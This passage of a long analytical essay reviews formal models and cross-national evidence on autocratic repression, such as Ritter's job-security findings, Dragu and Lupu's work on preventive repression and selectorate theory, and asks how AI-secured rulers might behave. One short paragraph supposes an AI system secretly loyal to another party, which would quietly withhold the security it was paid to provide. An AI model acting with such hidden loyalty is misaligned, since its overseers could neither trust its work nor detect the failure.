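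The Polish case is good evidence that the rulers overestimated their support, but weaker evidence that they opened up to rouse their supporters, since a government that simply thought it was popular would have done the same. Slantchev and Matush also leave out disloyal security forces, arguing that the forces would probably have obeyed and pointing out that the East German police dispersed demonstrators when told to. But Dragu and Gieczewski report in *Strength in Numbers?* (2024) that local offices of the Stasi, the secret police, ignored an order for mass arrests that Honecker and his security minister, Erich Mielke, gave on 8 October 1989. If that was the decisive failure, the East German government had lost control of its police as well as its Soviet backing.

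The model partly supports Hume because, among rulers with a moderate capacity to repress, those surest of winning a fight are the ones who open up. But they do so because they cannot repress hard enough to be safe. As the maximum level of repression approaches one, a despot's chance of survival approaches 100%, and opening up cannot improve on that. AI that gave rulers this capacity would remove their reason to risk opening up.

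Better targeting also makes openness more attractive at first. If the government can spare most of its supporters, they can defend it with little harm to themselves, while opponents still suffer the full harm of repression. But when the government can distinguish supporters from opponents almost perfectly, repression hardly hurts its own side, and the ruler goes back to repressing as much as he can. In 2019 Slantchev and Matush treated near-perfect targeting as an extreme case, and it is roughly what a government would hope to get from software that infers people's opinions from their messages.

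### Why cheaper prevention means more of it

Digital technology helps both protesters and police, and people argued for years about which side it helped more. Dragu and Lupu put both effects into one model. The government chooses how much effort to put into stopping an opposition group before it can organise, and at the same time the group chooses how much effort to put into bringing the government down. If prevention fails, the group's effort determines its chance of success. Better technology makes effort easier for both sides.

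They found that preventive repression always rises with technology. Technology makes prevention easier, so the government does more of it. The government also acts early because it knows that organising has become easier. The opposition, in contrast, may try harder because organising is easier, or give up because the police are more effective. Even a technology that helped only the protesters would increase preventive repression.

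Dragu and Lupu work through a simple version with formulas. In the table below, t is the level of technology, and both sides' costs fall in proportion as t rises.

| Technology (t) | Chance that the government stops the group early | Chance that the group wins if it does organise | Overall risk to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 3% |
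| 10 | 99% | 10% | 0.1% |

The risk to the government rises to about 32% when t is about 0.58, then falls towards zero. So technology could help bring down governments at an early stage and protect them later. In the bottom row, the government is almost perfectly secure and repression is at its highest level. The government keeps repressing after its opponents give up because they gave up in response to the repression.

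The result could be different if AI made organising harder for the opposition instead of easier. Suppose that prevention takes a tenth of the resources it does in the row where t is 1, but that organising takes a hundred times more, perhaps because machines have taken the jobs that gave strikers their power. The same formulas then give the government a 9% chance of stopping the group early, down from 50%, because it makes little effort to do so. Its overall risk is still under 1%. As in the worked example, the ruler represses less if the threat shrinks faster than the resources needed for repression.

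Dragu and Lupu cite research finding that governments now commit less killing, torture and other physical abuse than they did a few decades ago. Stronger norms and laws may explain this, but the model also suggests a less encouraging explanation. The worst violence tends to happen when a government confronts a movement that has already formed, so if surveillance and censorship stop movements from forming, governments have fewer occasions for it.

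In a later article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu offer China as an example. China has had nothing like the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989 recently, and they suggest this may be because the government is so good at preventing large protests. Most Chinese protests involve at most a few hundred people and target local officials. Their other example is Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak's government made poor use of digital surveillance and fell in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government uses it widely and has faced no comparable movement.

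Egypt is a doubtful example of prevention replacing violence, though. Sisi's security forces killed more than 800 people when they cleared a protest camp in Cairo in August 2013, and those killings surely also deterred later protests. Prevention can itself be violent, and Slantchev and Matush note that at its extreme it includes torture, disappearances and killings. So a fall in violence does not show that prevention is working or that a government has become more tolerant.

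Digital technology may also ease the dictator's dilemma. Tapping every telephone line in a country used to cost far too much, so a government had to either let people talk unmonitored or stop them from talking. Governments can now search online messages cheaply. Dragu and Lupu cite studies of China, where the government learns what people think by letting them criticise some of its policies online, but censors posts that might lead to collective action.

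### Guards who pocket the money

In the models described so far, a ruler who pays for repression gets it. Dragu and Gieczewski drop this assumption. In their model, a ruler gives part of his wealth to a security chief, who spends some of it on protecting the regime and pockets the rest. The ruler can't see how much the chief steals. The chief spends on security only because he would lose some of his own gains if the regime fell. He would lose the money he keeps at home, so the more he holds in a foreign bank, the less he has to lose.

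In the table below, a ruler has one unit of wealth and a security service so competent that spending the whole unit on it would guarantee his survival. The amount he spends on security then equals his chance of surviving. The first three rows follow from the paper's formulas. The last row extends the model to a machine that steals nothing.

| Who provides the security | Ruler's security budget | Spent on security (also the chance of survival) |
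|---|---|---|
| A chief who would lose everything | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A chief who would lose 80% of his gains | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| A chief who would lose 60% of his gains | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| A machine that steals nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even the most dependent chief pockets half the budget, because if he spent it all he would have nothing left to protect. As the chief becomes less dependent, the ruler pays more and gets less. Dragu and Gieczewski think this explains why governments with large security budgets can be weak. The Stasi grew throughout the 1980s until it was the world's largest secret police relative to population, but it failed in 1989. The Russian army had a large budget and good equipment but performed badly in Ukraine in 2022, partly because of corruption.

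Replacing a corrupt chief with obedient machines would let the ruler cut his budget from 0.83 to 0.50 and still get six times as much security. Anyone who judged the regime by its spending would think it was loosening control. Rulers have always lost part of their coercive power to theft, idleness and disobedience, so AI could sharply increase repression even if the ruler wanted no more of it than before.

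The machines might not be obedient. In the model, a chief who would lose no more than half of his gains if the ruler fell spends nothing on security, however much he gets. An AI system secretly loyal to someone else might be in the same position. The ruler would then be paying for protection that did not exist, and he might not find out until he needed it.

The chief in this model cares only about money, so the model leaves out guards who refuse orders on principle, as the Viscount of Orte did. Replacing guards with machines would remove that check too.

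The same substitution affects the rest of the elite. In the model of Bove and colleagues, the ruler pays members of the elite to stay loyal because they help him control the population. He needs that help more in a richer country, so he purges fewer of them there. If machines controlled the population, he would gain nothing by paying the elite. A ruler who no longer needed to fear his people might then repress his own officials more. Jun Koga Sudduth has a different theory, in which rulers purge when the elite is least able to organise against them.

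### What the ruler wants

Slantchev and Matush write that governments repress "for the same reason they do most everything else", which is to stay in power. Nearly all the models assume some version of this, but the assumption fails for a ruler nobody can remove. The table shows what each model implies for a ruler who would keep his office without doing anything to protect it.

| Model | What the ruler wants | What he does if nobody can remove him |
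|---|---|---|
| Wintrobe's tinpot | Office at the lowest cost | Stops repressing |
| Wintrobe's totalitarian | Power over people | Represses as much as he can |
| Gehlbach and colleagues | Office, less the cost of mobilising | Never mobilises, and chooses the mildest regime |
| Slantchev and Matush | Office at any price | Anything, since every level of repression suits him equally well |
| Dragu and Lupu | Office, less the cost of prevention | Stops repressing |
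| Dragu and Gieczewski | The wealth left after paying for security | Spends nothing on security |

Most of the rulers in the table relax, but some of these results depend on what the model assumes a ruler does when several levels of repression serve him equally well. Gehlbach and colleagues assume he picks the lowest. This hardly matters for an ordinary dictator, who seldom faces an exact tie. An irremovable ruler does equally well at every level, so he picks the lowest only because the model assumes it. Slantchev and Matush assume that repression uses none of the ruler's resources and do not specify how he would break a tie, so their model does not predict what an irremovable ruler would do.

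These results hold only if the ruler faces no threat. If he is merely suppressing one, the models still apply, and they mostly imply that he will repress heavily.

Models could reasonably leave out a ruler's other motives for repression when the danger of losing power outweighed them. Once that danger is gone, only those motives remain. The worked example can include them with one more term. Suppose the ruler gets a benefit b from each unit of repression, apart from any safety it brings, because he dislikes insults or wants everyone to share his faith. He then minimises Vθe^(−r) + cr − br. With no threat, the first term disappears, and he represses only if b exceeds c. If b is 0.5 and c is 2, he does not repress at all. If AI lowers c to 0.2, he represses as much as he physically can.

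## Cross-national studies of leaders' security and repression

Most of the formal models imply that a ruler whom nobody could remove would stop repressing. No such ruler has existed, so political scientists compare more secure rulers with less secure ones. They have many to compare, since 92 countries are autocracies and 74% of the world's people live under autocratic rule, according to WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026), which summarises the latest figures from the research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem).

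### Measuring repression and security

V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks about 3,500 experts to score countries on set questions. The two indices that matter most here run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The *Physical violence index* measures people's freedom from political killings and torture by the government (Our World in Data, 2026). It leaves out political imprisonment, so a government that jails its critics without torturing or killing them can score well. The *Freedom of expression index* covers people's freedom to discuss politics at home and in public, the freedom of the press, and academic and cultural expression (Our World in Data, 2025).

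Other researchers use human rights reports or news stories to measure repression, and they have several ways of measuring a ruler's security.

| Measure | How researchers build it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert scores, such as V-Dem's | Experts answer questions about a country, and a statistical model combines their answers | Experts know least about the most closed countries |
| Human rights scales, such as the Political Terror Scale | Coders grade the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department | Monitors look harder than they used to, so an unchanged country can seem to get worse |
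| Event counts | Software picks out beatings, raids and curfews from news reports | Reporters cannot work freely where repression is worst |
| Stability ratings | Analysts tell investors how likely a government is to stay in office | A country may look stable because its police keep it quiet |
| Estimated risk of losing office | A statistical model predicts it from the leader's age, time in office, economy and so on | The prediction treats a leader who survived by repressing as one who was safe anyway |

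The V-Dem Institute reports in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 61% of its experts were born or live in the country they mainly score. That helps in most places, but hardly anyone living in North Korea or Eritrea could answer V-Dem's questions candidly.

Countries can also rank in a surprising order, depending on what is scored. International IDEA's *Annex A. Rankings* (2025), which scores how well governments represent their people, gives Cuba 0.250, North Korea 0.187, and China and Eritrea 0. North Korea probably ranks above China because it holds direct national elections, though voters have no choice in them. On civil liberties, Freedom House's *North Korea* gives the country 3 points out of 60.

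One party has governed Singapore since 1959 without losing an election. V-Dem's freedom of expression score for the country, given for every year from 1960 to 2024 on TheGlobalEconomy's page *Singapore*, has stayed between 0.345 and 0.543. In 2024 it was 0.417, against a world average of 0.615. Over those six decades nobody came close to removing the ruling party, and the limits on speech neither loosened nor tightened much.

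### Why secure rulers might repress less often but more harshly

In her article *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (2014), the political scientist Emily Hencken Ritter found that leaders with more job security were less likely to begin repressing, but repressed more severely when they did. Her doctoral dissertation, *Conflict Processes and Courts* (2010), sets out the model and gives the size of the effects.

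In the model, a ruler and a group of citizens disagree about a policy, and the ruler offers the group part of what it wants. Conflict occurs only if the group refuses, in which case it chooses how hard to protest while the ruler chooses how hard to repress. Effort is a burden to both sides, and whichever side makes more of it is more likely to win. Losing the dispute halves the ruler's chance of staying in office, because his supporters think less of him.

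A defeat lowers a ruler's chance of staying in office by 45 percentage points if that chance was 90%, but by only 10 points if it was 20%. The secure ruler has more to lose, so he fights harder, and the group must fight harder too. But a harder fight does more harm to both sides. The group also knows that a secure ruler will probably stay whatever it does, so it settles for less, which he can grant at little risk.

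Ritter's formulas give the results below for rulers whose repression costs as much as the group's protest, half as much, or a tenth as much. Plain numbers are the level of repression when the ruler fights, and percentages are the share of the disputed policy he gives up when he makes a deal.

| Ruler's chance of staying in office | Same cost | Half the cost | A tenth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
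| 40% | Fights (0.05) | Fights (0.08) | Fights (0.10) |
| 60% | Gives up 48% | Fights (0.11) | Fights (0.14) |
| 80% | Gives up 30% | Gives up 25% | Fights (0.19) |
| 90% | Gives up 21% | Gives up 16% | Fights (0.21) |

More secure rulers make deals with their opponents more often, but those who still use repression do so more harshly. The deals are also worse for citizens, so a government that seldom represses because its opponents have accepted a fifth of what they wanted has not become more tolerant.

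A low cost of repression cancels much of the benefit of security. When repression costs a tenth as much as protest, a ruler makes a deal only if his chance of staying in office is above 96%, and that threshold approaches 100% as the cost approaches zero. AI that lowered the cost of repression would therefore make secure rulers fight in disputes that they now settle.

Ritter's model is less helpful for a ruler whom nobody can remove, because it assumes that losing a dispute halves any ruler's chance of staying in office, even if he had been certain to stay. The ruler in the model cares only about holding office, so he would gain nothing by repressing if defeat could not endanger his position.

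### Ritter's evidence

Ritter tested the model on 133 countries, democracies included, from 1990 to 2004. Her data on repression came from a computer program that read the opening sentences of Reuters news reports and recorded who did what to whom. She used three kinds of government action, which scholars of civil conflict had weighted by severity: armed attacks (10.4), beatings and other physical force (8.5), and curfews or martial law (5.8). She did the same for armed attacks, physical force and peaceful protest by citizens. She then averaged the severity of the events for each country and year, so that many mild incidents would not count the same as a few brutal ones.

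She measured leaders' job security with a rating from 0 to 12 that the PRS Group sells to investors. It combines the government's unity, its strength in the legislature and its popular support.

She then estimated two equations together. One predicts whether a country has any repression or protest in a given year, and the other predicts how severe any repression is. A single equation would have forced security to affect likelihood and severity in the same direction.

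The chance of any conflict in a year fell from nearly 90% under the least stable governments to just under 70% under the most stable. Across the same range, the severity of repression rose by almost 10%, which Ritter compares to the difference between censorship and sending police or soldiers to control a crowd. Multiplying the two changes suggests, very roughly, that the most stable governments repressed about a seventh less overall. Few countries are at either end of the scale, though. A more typical gap of about two points goes with a fall of about four percentage points in the chance of conflict.

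Ritter's model also predicted that conflict would be rarer where governments could repress easily, but it was more common. She used corruption as a proxy for easy repression, reasoning that corrupt officials have better access to the state's resources. Corruption is a loose proxy, so the result may be weak evidence of how rulers respond when repression becomes easier.

The main finding supports Hume up to a point, but it has several other possible explanations. Ritter counts a conflict whenever either side acts, so part of the fall in conflicts may be a fall in protest. The stability rating includes popular support, and popular governments have fewer protests to repress. News coverage could also matter. Reuters might report a minor beating in an open country but only a massacre in a closed one, which would make repression in closed countries seem rarer and harsher than it was. Because closed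 countries often have governments that look stable, this could produce both parts of the finding. Averaging the events doesn't solve the problem, because the mild ones are missing.

### Courts and torture treaties

*Tenure, Treaties, and Torture* (Conrad and Ritter 2011), the draft of an article published in 2013, examines whether joining the United Nations Convention Against Torture makes a government torture less. A treaty encourages people to make demands, which gives a ruler a reason to repress, but it also encourages victims to go to court, which gives him a reason to stop.

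Conrad and Ritter argue that a ruler who might soon lose power to a protest will repress despite the risk of losing in court later. A secure ruler has less to fear from protesters, so the risk of losing in court influences him more.

Governments that already avoid torture are more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would overstate its effect. Conrad and Ritter used a statistical method that accounts for this and found that the convention reduced torture under secure leaders but made no difference under insecure ones.

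This is the best evidence here that a secure ruler can be restrained, but only if something such as a court restrains him. Suppose that giving in to protesters would halve a ruler's chance of staying in office. In Conrad and Ritter's equations, a ruler with a 90% chance of staying in office represses at a level of 0.11 if a court is certain to penalise him for it. The level rises towards 0.45 as the court loses its power. For a ruler with a 20% chance, it rises from 0.025 to 0.10. So without a working court, the secure ruler represses more than four times as hard as the insecure one. People in the model also stop protesting as the court weakens, so the country would look quiet from outside.

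An independent court is not enough to restrain a ruler. In her dissertation, Ritter contrasts Chile under Pinochet, where judges were well protected from political interference but mostly upheld the government's abuses, with Argentina, where governments often removed judges but some courts still ruled against those in power. She argues that courts can restrain a ruler only if he expects somebody else, such as the army, an elite group or the public, to punish him for ignoring their rulings.

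A ruler secured by AI would no longer need these people's help. He could ignore his judges even if they were honest and free to speak. Foreign governments might put some pressure on him by withholding trade or aid, but only while he needed either.

### Protest and repression

The political scientist Christian Davenport reviewed decades of research on repression in *State Repression and Political Order* (2007). He found that governments almost always respond to challenges with some form of repression, a pattern he called the Law of Coercive Responsiveness. This finding seems to support the optimistic view that secure rulers would loosen control, because an unchallenged ruler would have nothing to respond to.

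The pattern is weaker for the worst violence. Sabine Carey's *The Use of Repression as Response to Domestic Dissent* (2010) examined the onset of state terror in 149 countries from 1977 to 2002. It tested whether demonstrations, strikes, riots, guerrilla warfare and revolutions raised the risk, and only guerrilla warfare did. If she is right, software that kept crowds off the streets would do little to prevent state terror.

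Davenport also found that single-party regimes repress less than other autocracies, while rulers who concentrate power in their own hands tend to repress more. A party gives a ruler other ways to manage people, such as jobs, favours and local officials who hear complaints. Parties also help regimes last, so the finding fits the idea that security brings milder rule. But the party itself could equally make the regime milder, by giving the ruler colleagues he has to listen to.

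The bigger difficulty is that people who expect violence stay at home, so a study that looks only at protests and the police response to them will miss those people. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, tried to get around this by using rainfall. Rain keeps some protesters at home, but they argue that it does not affect whether a government wants to repress. Protests that happen because the day is dry therefore work a little like an experiment, since neither side chose the weather.

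Ritter and Conrad (who now publishes as Monroe) used daily records for African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and for American states from 1974 to 1995. In 2024 they corrected some coding errors, which did not change their conclusions. In the corrected figures (Ritter and Monroe 2024), each extra protest in an African democracy is associated with 0.27 extra acts of repression. In African non-democracies the figure is 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. A simple comparison that leaves out the weather gives 0.23 for democracies and non-democracies together.

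Ritter and Conrad's explanation is that autocracies rely more on preventive repression, such as curfews, surveillance and the arrest of organisers. They argue that the groups that still protest are the most determined, so the government may decide that more force is useless and make concessions instead. The study did not measure preventive repression directly but used the lack of democracy as a sign of it, so some other difference between democracies and autocracies could be responsible. Rain may also keep the police indoors, which would undermine the method.

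Ritter's study of leaders' job security would mostly leave out this kind of repression. The only clearly preventive measures she counted were curfews and martial law, and her data came from Reuters reports, which are unlikely to mention an official warning a teacher to stay at home.

### Does repression keep rulers in office?

Repression may also make a ruler more secure. If so, a comparison of secure and insecure rulers would reflect both the effect of repression on security and the effect of security on repression.

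*Tenure through Tyranny* (Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood, 2022) tracks leaders in 69 African and Latin American countries month by month from 1990 to 2006. It compares how harshly each government responded to a challenge with the usual response to that kind of challenge. Leaders who responded less harshly than expected were more vulnerable to coups, presumably because their own side thought they were losing control. Leaders who responded far more harshly than expected were more likely to fall to a revolution.

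Repression therefore helped leaders keep their jobs only when they used about the right amount. Leaders who tolerated too much dissent had to worry about their generals, and those who killed too many people had to worry about the public. AI could remove both dangers. A ruler could then let a demonstration pass without worrying about looking weak to his officers, because he would no longer depend on them, or fire on it without fearing a revolution. The study gives no reason to expect one response over the other, because every leader in it had to consider both dangers.

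In *Repression Works* (2022), Yuri Zhukov argues that moderate government violence makes an armed rebellion worse, because it angers people without making it too dangerous to support the rebels. Above a certain level of violence, the rebels lose fighters faster than they can replace them and the rebellion collapses, even if the government has killed more innocent people than the rebels have.

The threshold depends on how well each side can identify the other's supporters. If three out of four rebel shots hit government supporters, but only one in four government shots hits a rebel supporter, the government has to fire three times as often to do equal damage, and most of its shots hit the wrong people. A government that knows exactly who the rebels are can win with much less violence. Zhukov found signs of a threshold in Chechnya, using records of more than 35,000 violent acts by Russian forces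 and their local allies and about 9,500 by rebels between 2000 and 2012. He found similar signs in data from 71 countries, though the level of violence needed varied.

With mass surveillance, travel restrictions and censorship, a ruler with AI could crush a rebellion with fewer deaths, but the population would be less free. Once he had won, he would have to keep these measures in place, because dismantling them would give the next challenger an opening. Zhukov points out that fighting returned to Chechnya in the 1990s after two centuries of efforts to suppress it, including mass deportation.

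This is evidence against the idea that a ruler relaxes once he has won. But it comes from civil wars, and many autocrats have never fought one. It also depends on a new challenger eventually being able to arm himself and recruit, which might be impossible against a government with robot soldiers.

### From fairly secure to irremovable

All these studies compare rulers who could have lost power. Mubarak, Qaddafi and Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali held office for all 15 years that Ritter studied, and all three fell to uprisings in 2011.

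Studies of past rulers can measure what happens when a ruler's risk of falling drops from 10% to 2%, but a drop from 2% to zero could have quite different effects. At 2%, a ruler still pays for his police as insurance and still has to consider how colleagues, judges and generals will react. At zero, he would no longer need the insurance, which would favour loosening, but he would no longer need the colleagues either, which would remove restraints on him. No country in the data has gone through either change completely.

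## Cross-national studies of rulers who need fewer allies, soldiers or taxpayers

An AI-secured ruler would need very few people. Past rulers have differed widely in how many supporters they needed, so political scientists can compare how they treated everyone else. Ritter found that leaders at less risk of losing office repress less often but more severely. That risk is separate from dependence on other people, since a ruler may be able to govern without his ministers and still fear them.

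### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory uses the number of supporters a ruler needs to predict how he will treat people. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the people whose support keeps a ruler in office his "winning coalition". In a democracy this might be half the voters, and under a junta it might be a few dozen officers. The "selectorate" is the larger pool he could draw supporters from.

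A ruler can reward the supporters he needs with private goods, such as cash, or with public goods, which benefit everyone. Suppose a road costs 1,000 to build and is worth 20 to each person. A ruler who needs 100 supporters would have to give them 2,000 in cash to please them as much as the road would, so he builds the road. A ruler who needs only ten can please them as much with 200 in cash, so he pays them instead. A ruler who needs no supporters has no reason to build the road or hand out cash.

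The size of the selectorate, the pool from which a ruler picks his supporters, affects how much he has to pay them. Ten supporters picked from a pool of 20 each have about an even chance of keeping a place under the next ruler, but ten picked from a pool of 1,000 each have about a 1% chance. Those picked from the larger pool have much more to lose if he falls, so they will stay loyal for less pay. A ruler who needs only a few supporters and can easily replace them keeps most of the country's wealth for himself. This makes office more valuable to him and gives him more reason to repress anyone who might take it.

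Free speech and free assembly are also public goods, but they help people organise against the ruler. In selectorate theory, rulers with small coalitions withhold them for that reason, although those who live on taxes may have to allow some freedom because productive workers need to communicate. Neither consideration would matter to a ruler whom nobody could remove. He would save money by not building roads, but almost none by banning newspapers. The theory therefore predicts that he would neglect people, but it gives no particular reason for him to silence them. Neglect could still be lethal if people depended on him for food.

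Bueno de Mesquita has used the example of Leopold II, who ruled two countries in very different ways. Belgium, where Leopold needed parliament, restricted child labour in 1889 and gave all adult men the vote in 1893. In the Congo, where he needed only a small armed force, he treated villagers with notorious brutality. The comparison is useful because it holds the ruler's character constant. But parliament was mostly responsible for the Belgian reforms, and European racism towards the Congolese also helps to explain the difference.

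Broader evidence on public goods is consistent with this. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu found that personalist dictatorships grow more slowly than democracies, while dictatorships with stronger institutions grow about as fast as democracies. They attribute the gap to some combination of low private investment, poor public goods and conflict.

### Personal power and repression

Researchers who study personalism have to judge how much power a dictator holds himself and how much his party and army hold. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* describes an index that Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compiled for dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. It is based on eight questions, answered for each regime in each year.

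| Control over party and government | Control over armed force |
|---|---|
| Do people need to be loyal to the leader to get high office? | Does he personally control the security services? |
| Did he create a new ruling party after taking power? | Does he promote loyal officers or force others to retire? |
| Does he choose the party's executive committee? | Has he created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself? |
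| Is that committee missing, or does it approve whatever he decides? | Does he imprison or kill officers without a fair trial? |

A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1. The average leader's score rises quickly in his first years in power and levels off after about twenty. Older classifications labelled a whole regime as personalist or not, so they could not show a ruler gathering power gradually.

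In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues used new data on degrees of personalism and found that repression increases as dictators concentrate power in their own hands. They suggest that such rulers put loyalists in charge of the security services, and that loyalists are more willing to use force to keep the regime in power. This is evidence against the view that a ruler with no strong colleagues would be milder.

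Part of the link between personalism and repression may come from how researchers measure them. When a ruler has an officer shot without trial, his personalism score goes up. Many repression datasets also count violence against members of the security forces, as Jun Koga Sudduth notes in *Purging Militaries*, so the same killing can count toward both measures.

A personalist ruler may also have reason to be afraid. Chin and colleagues found that filling the security forces with personal loyalists did not protect regimes from coups and rebellions, and may have made them more likely. If personalist rulers repress because they are still in danger, that is consistent with Hume's view that fear makes rulers harsh.

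Both the kind and the number of supporters a ruler relies on seem to matter. In a study of 121 countries from 1946 to 2010, José Alemán found that communist regimes tended to restrict civil liberties while military regimes tended to use extrajudicial violence. A ruler who relied on software might be more like the communist regimes, since he could easily monitor people.

### Personally loyal security forces

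Chin and colleagues looked more closely at the military side of personalism. Their score combines the four questions in the right-hand column of the table with a fifth, whether the ruler decides who gets the top military posts.

Raising personal control from a typical level to one that about a sixth of regimes exceed lowered the yearly risk of a major nonviolent uprising by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. That is a drop of more than a third, from a risk that was already below 4%.

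When uprisings did happen, repression rose more where the ruler had more personal control of his forces. Chin and colleagues found this by comparing repression during 181 uprisings in 81 countries with its level in the three previous years. The difference was large in the first year and had disappeared by about the fifth. In Belarus, where Alexander Lukashenko's eldest son sat on the Security Council, the police broke up protests by some 20,000 people within days in 2006, and arrested at least 30,000 people during the protests of 2020 and 2021.

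Loyalists fight for a ruler mainly because they would do badly under anyone else. After uprisings in 1991, Saddam Hussein created a Special Republican Guard under his younger son, Qusay, and recruited it from loyal tribes and his home region. These men defended him through the 1990s, and only the American invasion of 2003 ended his rule. But favouring some units alienates others, and the security forces of Libya, Syria and Yemen split in 2011. Obedient machines would not worry about their careers under the next ruler or resent a better-paid unit, so they could deter protest more effectively than any human guard. Violence might then fall in ordinary years but be worse in the rare year when people protested anyway.

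Choosing people for loyalty usually means accepting less competence. Chin and colleagues think this matters little for shooting unarmed protesters but does matter for intelligence work. When officers don't know who the opponents are, they punish whole communities. AI that reliably obeyed and was good at identifying people would remove this trade-off.

*Purging Militaries* contains evidence that a ruler's control over his officers can reduce violence against civilians. Sudduth compiled data on 1,007 purges by 566 leaders between 1965 and 2005. In countries where the ruler had removed more than 100 officers at once in the previous five years, government forces killed fewer civilians. Smaller purges, and purges of only the top generals, made no clear difference. Sudduth suggests that mass purges break the ties between officers and their troops and make the remaining officers resentful, so they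 carry out repression less willingly or less well.

The study counts only killings of civilians, but it identifies a real limit on past dictators. When they protected themselves from their own security forces, they made those forces worse at repression. A ruler who replaced officers with machines that worked would avoid this problem.

### Whether personal power or repression comes first

Personal power might lead rulers to repress, but they might also have gained that power by repressing. A president who gained personal power by jailing his rivals would score highly for both, and it would be a mistake to attribute the repression to the power.

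A threat could also cause both. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that a failed coup shows a ruler that he is in danger and temporarily weakens the people who might stop him from taking more power. After soldiers tried to overthrow Turkey's government in July 2016, it dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. The following year, voters approved constitutional changes that greatly increased the powers of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

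Egorov and Sonin explain how repression could lead a ruler to choose incompetent advisers. In their model, whoever wins a struggle for power decides whether to execute the loser, and a ruler who has repressed opponents is more likely to be executed if he falls. He therefore appoints advisers who are too incompetent to tell whether he is vulnerable. They stay loyal because they cannot judge when betraying him would benefit them.

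Chin and colleagues tried to rule this out. They scored each regime on 1 January, so a protest later in the year could not have caused that year's score, and they controlled for repression in the previous three years. Their result also held when they added other possible causes. But a ruler who expects trouble may appoint loyalists in December because he plans to use them in the spring, and no timing test can detect that.

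The likely effect of AI depends on the direction of causation. If personal power makes rulers harsher, then giving a moderate dictator machines that replace his colleagues would probably make him harsher too. If harsh rulers collect more power, the same machines might leave a moderate dictator unchanged, and the statistics would be a reason to expect harsh rulers to acquire them.

### Oil instead of taxes

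Oil helps a little with this problem, because torture cannot create an oilfield. Oil also makes rulers less dependent on taxpayers, and an economy without human workers might do so to a much greater degree.

DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that repression reduces a government's tax revenue, because people who are imprisoned or killed stop paying tax and those who see their neighbours disappear become less willing to pay. A government funded mainly by oil loses much less revenue this way, so it has less reason to avoid repression.

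They tested this on 141 countries, democracies included, from 1977 to 1999. They scored each government's physical integrity violations from 0 to 8, with 8 the worst. They counted countries as oil exporters if fuel made up more than a third of their export revenue. For an otherwise typical country, being an exporter raised the chance of a score of 4 or worse by about 10 percentage points. Going from the lowest to the highest oil and gas income per person raised the chance of a score of 5 or worse by about 41 points, though few countries are near either end of that range.

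DeMeritt and Young also included a measure of how insecure each leader was. Insecure leaders seemed to repress more, as Hume would expect, but this effect was clear in only two of the six versions of the analysis, while the effect of oil was clear in all six. The oil effect weakened in some further tests. For example, when they allowed for the high levels of both oil and repression in the Middle East and North Africa, income per person clearly predicted only one of their three measures of abuse, although being an oil exporter still predicted all three.

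Most of the increase was in the middle of the scale. DeMeritt and Young think oil removes the immediate cost of repression but not the danger of a later revolt, so rulers stop short of the worst abuses. A ruler with both automated industry and robot soldiers would lose that reason for restraint too.

Others argue that oil money reduces repression because rulers can spend it to prevent unrest. In February and March 2011, soon after crowds brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending, including on housing and salaries. Few Saudis protested. But the government also banned demonstrations and sent troops to Bahrain, where the monarchy was crushing an uprising. The new spending included 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, so the king used the money for both co-optation and repression.

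King Abdullah spent money on Saudis in 2011 because he was worried about unrest. Oil gives a ruler money to prevent unrest, but his reason to spend it comes from the possibility of unrest, and an AI-secured ruler might have the money without that reason. Ordinary Saudis could still cause trouble, so the case is only mildly reassuring about how a ruler would treat people who could not.

### Purges before and after security

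A ruler who wants to stop depending on his officers has to remove people who can still overthrow him. In 1999 Pakistan's elected prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Officers loyal to Musharraf arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) uses a two-period model to explain when rulers take this risk. In the first period, the ruler decides how hard to purge his officers, who see what he is doing and either stage a coup at once or wait. If they wait, the purge takes effect, and in the second period he offers them a share of the country's wealth. They can accept it or stage a coup.

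Suppose a coup would succeed with probability 0.2 now, and 0.5 later if the ruler does not purge his officers. The officers will tolerate a purge that cuts the later probability to 0.2, because waiting leaves them no worse off. If he cut it further, they would do better to strike immediately, so he purges only until it reaches 0.2.

A purge weakens the officers, so the ruler can offer them less. Suppose a successful coup would give them 0.8 of the country's wealth, with the rest destroyed in the fighting. If a coup has a 0.5 chance of success, he must offer them 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If a purge cuts that chance to 0.2, he need offer only 0.16. He therefore purges if doing so costs him no more than the 0.24 he saves.

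| Chance that a coup would succeed now | Chance later, without a purge | What the ruler does | What the officers do | Chance later, after any purge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Purges | Wait | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Purges harder | Wait | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Does not purge | Wait | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Does not purge | Stage a coup at once | They have already acted |
| 0 | 0 | Does not purge | Wait | 0 |

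If the officers' chances are the same now as later, even a mild purge would make waiting worse for them than striking, so the ruler leaves them alone. If they expect to be weaker later, they strike whether or not he purges them.

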